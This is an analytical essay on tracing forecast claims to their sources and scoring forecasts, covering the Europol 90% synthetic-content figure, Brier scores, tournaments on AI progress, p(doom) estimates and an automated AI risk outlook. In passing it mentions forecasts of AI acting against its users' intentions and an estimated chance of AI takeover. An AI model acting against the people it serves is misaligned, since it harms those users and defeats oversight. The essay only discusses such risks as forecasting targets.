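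On page 5 of its report, Europol wrote that, according to experts, "as much as 90% of online content may be synthetically generated by 2026". The Brussels Times dropped "as much as" and changed "may" to "will". The headline of Harrison's article, *Experts: 90% of Online Content Will Be AI-Generated by 2026*, has the same changes, although the article itself quotes Europol correctly.

Finding out who the experts are takes longer. Europol's introduction mentions more than 80 law enforcement experts who took part in workshops, and a reader could easily assume that the number came from them, but the footnote cites a 2020 book by the writer Nina Schick. Reason's *That Time We Tried To Make Sense of a Statistic* traced the number from a New York Times article through Europol to the passage in Schick's book. Victor Riparbelli, the head of Synthesia, had told Schick that synthetic video might make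 up as much as 90% of all video in three to five years. Synthesia makes synthetic video for businesses, so he had a commercial interest in the forecast.

Europol's staff may have thought the figure credible, which would be some evidence for it. But Europol specializes in crime and gives no calculation for the figure. Its evidence on how criminals use deepfakes deserves more trust than a remark about the whole internet based on one book.

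The claim has no stated probability, and its date and scope vary. In one article, Schick applied the figure to online video within five to seven years and called it perhaps "an ambitious estimate". In a February 2021 interview in Schaefer's *The hope and peril of synthetic content* (2021), she expected that, over the same period, it would become "increasingly evident" that AI would make all content, wholly or partly. RightsTech's *CES* (2023) reports that she gave 2025 as the date. Riva Media's speaker biography, *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, gives 2030. It also lists Synthesia among the companies she advises, which would matter here if she began advising it before the book. Five years after the book, in *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalled his own forecast differently again.

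| Version | Share | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riparbelli, in Schick's 2020 book | up to 90% | all video | 2023–2025 |
| Europol, 2022 | as much as 90% | online content | 2026 |
| Schick, reported by RightsTech in 2023 | 90% | content, at least partly AI-made | 2025 |
| Riparbelli, recalling it in 2025 | 95% | internet content | 2025 |
| Riva Media, on Schick's book | over 90% | online content | 2030 |
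| UTS, on Europol, 2026 | 92% | material on the internet | not given |

Europol's forecast is worded so that almost nothing could prove it wrong. "As much as 90%" is compatible with 5%, and Reason jokes that the forecast has technically already come true. Nobody has specified whether to count files, words or hours of viewing. Europol also includes media "manipulated" by AI, which might cover an ordinary photo that a phone automatically improved.

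Several writers have tested the claim anyway, using a study by the marketing company Graphite. Graphite sampled 65,000 English-language articles and found that AI had written about half of the newest ones. *EU predicts AI supremacy online in 2026* (2025), a blog post that credits the forecast to the European Union as a whole, called the forecast "remarkably prescient". The Brussels Times thought events didn't seem to be moving that fast. They reached opposite conclusions because the study doesn't measure what the forecast predicted. It covers new articles, leaves out video, and doesn't give AI's share of everything already online. Suppose a website has 1,000 articles by people and adds 100 a year, half of them by AI. After three years, AI has written 150 of its 1,300 articles, or about 12%. UTS also confused the share of new articles with the share of everything online when it described Graphite's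 52% as a share of the information on the internet.

Reason investigated the claim, and CIMPLE Explorer (2024), a database of fact-checks, records that the Norwegian organisation Faktisk.no rated it "not verifiable" in May 2024. Neither check is a correction by Europol, so anyone about to publish the figure should also look for a later version of the report on Europol's website.

After all six checks, an accurate version would be:

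For a book published in 2020, the head of an AI video company told the author that up to 90% of video might be synthetic within three to five years. In 2022 Europol repeated the figure as an expert estimate for all online content by 2026. Neither version defines its terms clearly enough to be tested.

This version is also much less interesting, which probably explains why people prefer the others.

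### Unverifiable or false

A claim is false if the evidence contradicts it. It is unverifiable if the available evidence can't settle it, perhaps because the terms are vague or a company keeps the data private. Some forecasts are neither, because their date hasn't arrived. Whether the named source made a forecast and whether the forecast is right are separate questions.

| Claim | Did the named source make it? | Is the forecast right? |
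|---|---|---|
| A World Economic Forum document confirms six billion deaths in 2025 | No, as far as fact-checkers could find | No |
| Deagel predicted 248 million Americans by 2020 | Yes | No |
| Europol predicted that 92% of the internet would be AI-made | No | Unverifiable without a definition and a date |
| Frey and Osborne predicted that 47% of US jobs would disappear by 2033 | No, they estimated a risk | Undecided until 2033 |
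| The US government says AI threatens human extinction | Not in the Gladstone report | Unverifiable at present |

When a citation turns out to be bad, readers should discard the support it gave the claim, but they shouldn't treat the bad citation as evidence that the claim is wrong. Suppose someone gave a claim a 20% chance of being true, then raised this to 50% on reading that a police agency had predicted it. If they learn that the agency was repeating one businessman, they should return to about 20%, adjusted slightly for his expertise and commercial interests. The exception is a claim that would have left evidence if it were true, because failing to find that evidence counts against it. If a World Economic Forum paper about six billion deaths existed, someone would very probably have produced it by the time fact-checkers went looking for it.

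Tracing these claims to their sources turns up information that readers can use. AI wrote about half of the newest English-language articles that Graphite sampled, and this share has grown quickly since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The share of American jobs at high risk of automation was 47% by one method and 9% by another, so anyone planning retraining from either figure should first check which assumption fits the jobs in question. Someone quoting the Gladstone report can write, "Consultants hired by the US State Department warned in 2024 that, in the worst case, AI could threaten human extinction. The department has not adopted their view."

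## Scoring forecasts, including those that cannot be scored

Once readers know who made a forecast, they can track that forecaster's accuracy. A single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong, so scoring works best over many forecasts judged by the same rule.

### The Brier score

The most common rule for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score:

(p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone with no opinion who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 has done worse than that person.

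| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

The bolder forecaster does far better in one case and far worse in the other. If both give the same forecasts for ten events and six happen, the cautious forecaster averages 0.28 and the bold one 0.36, so the cautious forecaster scores better even though most of the events happened. If eight happen, the averages are 0.32 and 0.18. The two would tie if 67.5% of events happened, which is halfway between their forecasts.

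Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event is 40% likely can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so and 0.54 by saying 95%. Without the square, the same person would do best by saying 0%.

Comparing forecasters' scores is fair only when they answer the same questions. Anyone can get an average Brier score of 0.0001 by giving a 1% chance to each of a hundred events that were never going to happen.

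### Scoring a date

For a forecast of when something will happen, the usual rule is the continuous ranked probability score. At each moment, it takes the chance the forecaster gave to the event having happened by then, subtracts 1 if it has happened or 0 if it hasn't, and squares the result. The score is the total over time:

∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

F(t) is the forecast chance of arrival by time t, and H(t) is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. With yearly figures, this amounts to adding up one Brier score for each year.

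The invented distribution for the software engineering trial gave a 14% chance of a pass by the end of 2027, 30% by 2028, 42% by 2029 and 51% by 2030. If the first pass comes in 2029, the score is 0.14² + 0.30² + (0.42 − 1)² + (0.51 − 1)², or 0.69. The table compares this with the scores of two people who each name one year with certainty.

| First pass | Spread of probabilities | "2028" | "2030" |
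|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.81 | 1 | 3 |
| 2028 | 1.09 | 0 | 2 |
| 2029 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| After 2030 | 0.55 | 3 | 1 |

A forecaster who names a single year scores the number of years they miss by, counting no years after 2030. The spread forecast avoids the worst scores in the table, but it can't match a correct guess. The scorers have to agree on the last year in advance, because otherwise the score would keep growing if the event never happened.

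### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

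| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each figure as a single yes-or-no forecast gives average Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the specialists. Both groups would have done better by saying 50% every time.

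It is less clear how many separate mistakes this represents. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. But better models raise scores on every test, and if the four results always came together, the chance could be as high as 2.3%. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten) that some experts see one large error shared by all four forecasts and expect forecasters to do better in future. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past, works badly for AI.

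Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. Participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did.

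More recently, Benjamin Todd, who has written about AGI for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, checked 18 months of AI progress against forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that researchers did better but still underestimated it, and that the forecasters who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders. He suggests that readers who took a leader's "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

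Todd includes his own failures. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. Three of his five formal forecasts landed inside his ranges, and the other two were much too low. This is weak evidence about his calibration because, if the ranges were meant to capture the truth 80% of the time, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two in five about a quarter of the time.

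His method has other limits. Most of his questions are about benchmark scores and sales, which tend to rise together, so they provide fewer independent tests than they appear to. He also judged his earlier, informal predictions himself.

He also made the comparison in October, though many of the forecasts were for the end of December. An early check can show that a forecast was too low, as when a model scores 94% against a forecast of 32%, but a forecast can't be shown to be too high until the deadline. Todd's own median forecast for the leading AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, and he admits that his figure may prove too high.

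Even so, the large misses on FrontierMath and the 2022 results make it hard to doubt that most forecasters underestimated AI's test scores. The claim that they underestimated AI in general is less well supported. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now, and he thinks they were right.

### Hit or miss

Public ledgers record well-known predictions and mark them right or wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 forecasts in early September and had settled five, one as a hit and four as misses. Another ledger, the AI Prophecy Index, describes its grading as "AI-assisted editorial assessment" and tells readers to check the sources.

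Whether one correct prediction in five is a bad record depends on how confident the speakers were. If each had given their prediction a 20% chance, one hit in five would be perfect calibration. If they had all meant 90%, the chance of doing this badly would be about 1 in 2,000, assuming the events were independent. When the speakers gave no probability, a ledger can't show which case applies, and a "might" counts the same as a "will".

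The one hit was the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The ledger's front page doesn't give the odds. A bet doesn't show that either side expected the event, because someone who thinks it 20% likely can sensibly bet on it, at the right odds, against someone who thinks it 10% likely. If the event happens, the 20% forecast gets a better Brier score than the 10% forecast (0.64 against 0.81, where lower is better), but both scores are poor.

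In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists, and that people should stop training them. The ledger counted this as a miss because the number of radiologists rose by 17%. The increase is good evidence against his advice, but it doesn't settle his claim about ability, because employers may keep radiologists even if software reads scans better.

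The ledger's settled predictions mostly expected too much of AI, while Todd's examples mostly expected too little. Much of this difference comes from how the questions were selected. The ledger collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and those with the earliest deadlines are settled first. Todd's quantitative questions are mostly about how high a number will go by a later date, and low forecasts can be proven wrong before that date, as soon as the number passes them. Neither collection shows whether people expect too much of AI overall.

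### Probabilities of catastrophe

If a forecast that AI will kill everyone came true, nobody would be left to score it. People in AI still give probabilities for this outcome, which they call p(doom), short for "probability of doom". In a September 2026 Financial Times column, Tim Harford asks what a sensible estimate would look like. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%, and Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate.

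Harford objects to the purpose of the numbers as much as to their accuracy. He writes that people make predictions to pass the time, attract attention or build a reputation, and only sometimes to make better decisions. Even an accurate number may not help with a decision. He describes a computer manufacturer that carefully forecast demand for computing power but never asked whether people would buy that power in mainframes or in laptops. He suspects that people may trade p(doom) estimates to avoid discussing regulation rather than to begin discussing it. His criticism applies to a number given alone, but it has less force when the forecaster also explains how the harm would happen and what could prevent it.

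Narayanan and Kapoor made a more technical case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Forecasters could justify a probability by pointing to how often similar things have happened, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. They could also derive it from a theory, as astronomers do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and readers then have to rely on the forecaster's record.

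Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record won't help in judging their forecasts about AI. Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI, and scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably which forecaster was better.

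That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck obscures the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 80,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, roughly 800 would be enough. So exaggeration of small risks can be detected, given enough rare events of a similar kind. The objection still holds for human extinction, which has no comparable set of events.

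They also see reasons why estimates might be too high. People who fear AI are more likely to become AI forecasters. Under another scoring rule, the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which encourages unsure forecasters to raise their estimates.

The main example is the 2022 tournament, where the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a follow-up project with 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. These are past estimates and shouldn't be taken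 as either camp's current views.

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if anyone's forecasts deserved weight, it was the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that specialists forecast less accurately. That reason is weaker now that the two groups have tied overall and the specialists have done better on AI. Superforecasters who gave low estimates because they expected slow AI progress also have a reason to raise them. But this doesn't show that 3% was right, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on extinction.

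### Does every decision imply a probability?

Governments have to decide whether to act, whatever they think of the forecasts. Suppose a safety law would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of a disaster that would do $20 trillion of damage. On expected cost alone, the law is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%, because 0.5 × 0.1% × $20 trillion is $10 billion. A minister who rejects the law on expected cost is acting as if the chance were below 0.1%, even if they refuse to give a number.

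In a discussion on AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. He accepted their advice to choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also do good if the risk is high. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let people track who forecasts AI progress well.

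These replies show that policymakers can't avoid the question, but an implied probability is no better founded than a stated one. Narayanan and Kapoor also answer, on grounds of legitimacy, that a government that imposes burdens on people owes them a reason they can examine. I would therefore use the numbers more narrowly. "Probably above 0.1%" is easier to defend than "3%", and it is enough for the minister's decision.

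Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position when they reposted the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They generally favour numbers in forecasting, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, but they want policymakers to know that these particular probabilities don't come from a tested model. They don't accuse forecasters of meaning to mislead.

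Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes also asking how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He imagines a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, the evidence against is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. Someone going by the visible sides would put the probability of a star at 1/3.

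An expert who says 25% might mean 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance. They might also mean 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, which has the same one-to-three ratio of for to against. A policymaker would want to know which the expert means, but in the second case they would still have to make a decision, and scorers would have very little to check.

### Learning from smaller harms

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO (Harford calls it the Automatic AI Risks Outlook). The website publishes forecasts by four leading AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes how each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The models do this every week, and AIRO publishes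 the median.

On 10 September 2026, the models' median forecast was a 0.47% chance by 2030, and 6% by 2050, that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute's human experts had given 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The minister with the $10 billion law could act without deciding who was right about 2030, since both figures are above the 0.1% threshold. If the law cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 1% and both figures would be below it.

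AIRO also forecasts observable damage, such as cyber incidents, human-caused epidemics and incidents in which AI acts against its users' intentions. It uses several levels of severity and deadlines as close as six months. One level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford, though sceptical of p(doom), thinks we might learn something about larger losses from these smaller ones.

They can do so by testing the forecasters or by extending a trend. If AIRO gave a 5% chance to each of 200 harms, about ten should happen, and 30 would show that the forecasts were too low. The harms would have to be reasonably independent, though, because one large attack could cross several thresholds at once. As an invented example of a trend, suppose that AI incidents costing over $1 billion happened ten times a year and those costing over $10 billion once a year. If each tenfold increase in cost kept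 making incidents ten times rarer, one costing over $1 trillion would happen about once a century.

This resembles the reasoning about asteroids, but large and small asteroids obey the same physics, whereas a fraud committed with AI and a takeover by AI may have little in common. titotal objects in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths for a reliable trend, and that a trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people worry about. This objection weakens the case for extrapolating to extinction much more than the case for testing models on smaller harms. Those harms can show whether AIRO's models forecast cyberattacks well, which would be useful even if it revealed little about extinction.

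The quality of the forecasters is also disputed. The institute says an AI model matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. But *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which summarises 11 analyses by Metaculus, found that the site's best human forecasters still beat individual AI systems as of May. Alexander reports that AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too, and that they were noticeably worse at conditional forecasts in a test about a year ago. The four models also learned from much of the same writing, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experts.

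Forecasts that look comparable with AIRO's can rest on different definitions or conditions. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk, but they used a far wider definition of catastrophe. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, a condition he hopes won't hold. Harford gives AIRO's figure for 2050 as less than 5%, but it was 6% at launch. He may have made a mistake or seen a later week's median, and a date beside the number would have shown which.

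### Announcing a revision

Someone who changes a forecast should give the old number, the new number, confirmation that both use the same definition, the reason for the change, and what would change it again. Here is how the forecasters in the invented software engineering example could do it:

> On 7 October 2026 we gave a 30% chance that an AI system would pass the trial by the end of 2028, and as of 5 April 2027 we give 43%. The trial and the rule for judging it are the same. We had given about a 4% chance of a pass before now, and none came, which lowers our forecast from 30% to 27%. But in February a system completed 78% of the tasks in a trial at a real company. We think this result is twice as likely if a pass is coming by the end of 2028 as if it isn't, which raises our forecast to 43%. Another company will hold a trial soon, and we think there is a 40% chance that the system there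 will complete at least 85% of the tasks. If it does, we expect to move to about 64%, and if it doesn't, to about 29%.

The doubling applies to the odds. A 27% chance means odds of 27 to 73, and doubling the first number gives 54 to 73, which is a chance of about 43%.

The weighted average of the last two figures must also equal the present one: 0.4 × 64% + 0.6 × 29% = 43%. If the average were higher, the forecasters would already expect to raise their number and should do so now. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for questions whose answers would move a forecast this much. They interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions.

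"New evidence" is too vague a reason for revising a forecast. Todd gives more specific reasons for his later forecasts of faster progress. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark could be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A reader can check whether either mistake affects someone else's forecast.

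Precise forecasts are easier to revise. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, with arguments for earlier and later dates. If he changes his mind, he can put three new dates beside the old ones. If he decides that the definition was wrong, he can give a final forecast under the old definition alongside his first under the new one, so that readers can tell whether his expectations have changed too.

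The old forecast should also stay public and keep counting towards the forecaster's score. If someone says 30% for 600 days and then 95% for the last 30 days before the event happens, their Brier score should be about 0.47, the average over all 630 days, rather than 0.0025, the score for the last 30 days alone.
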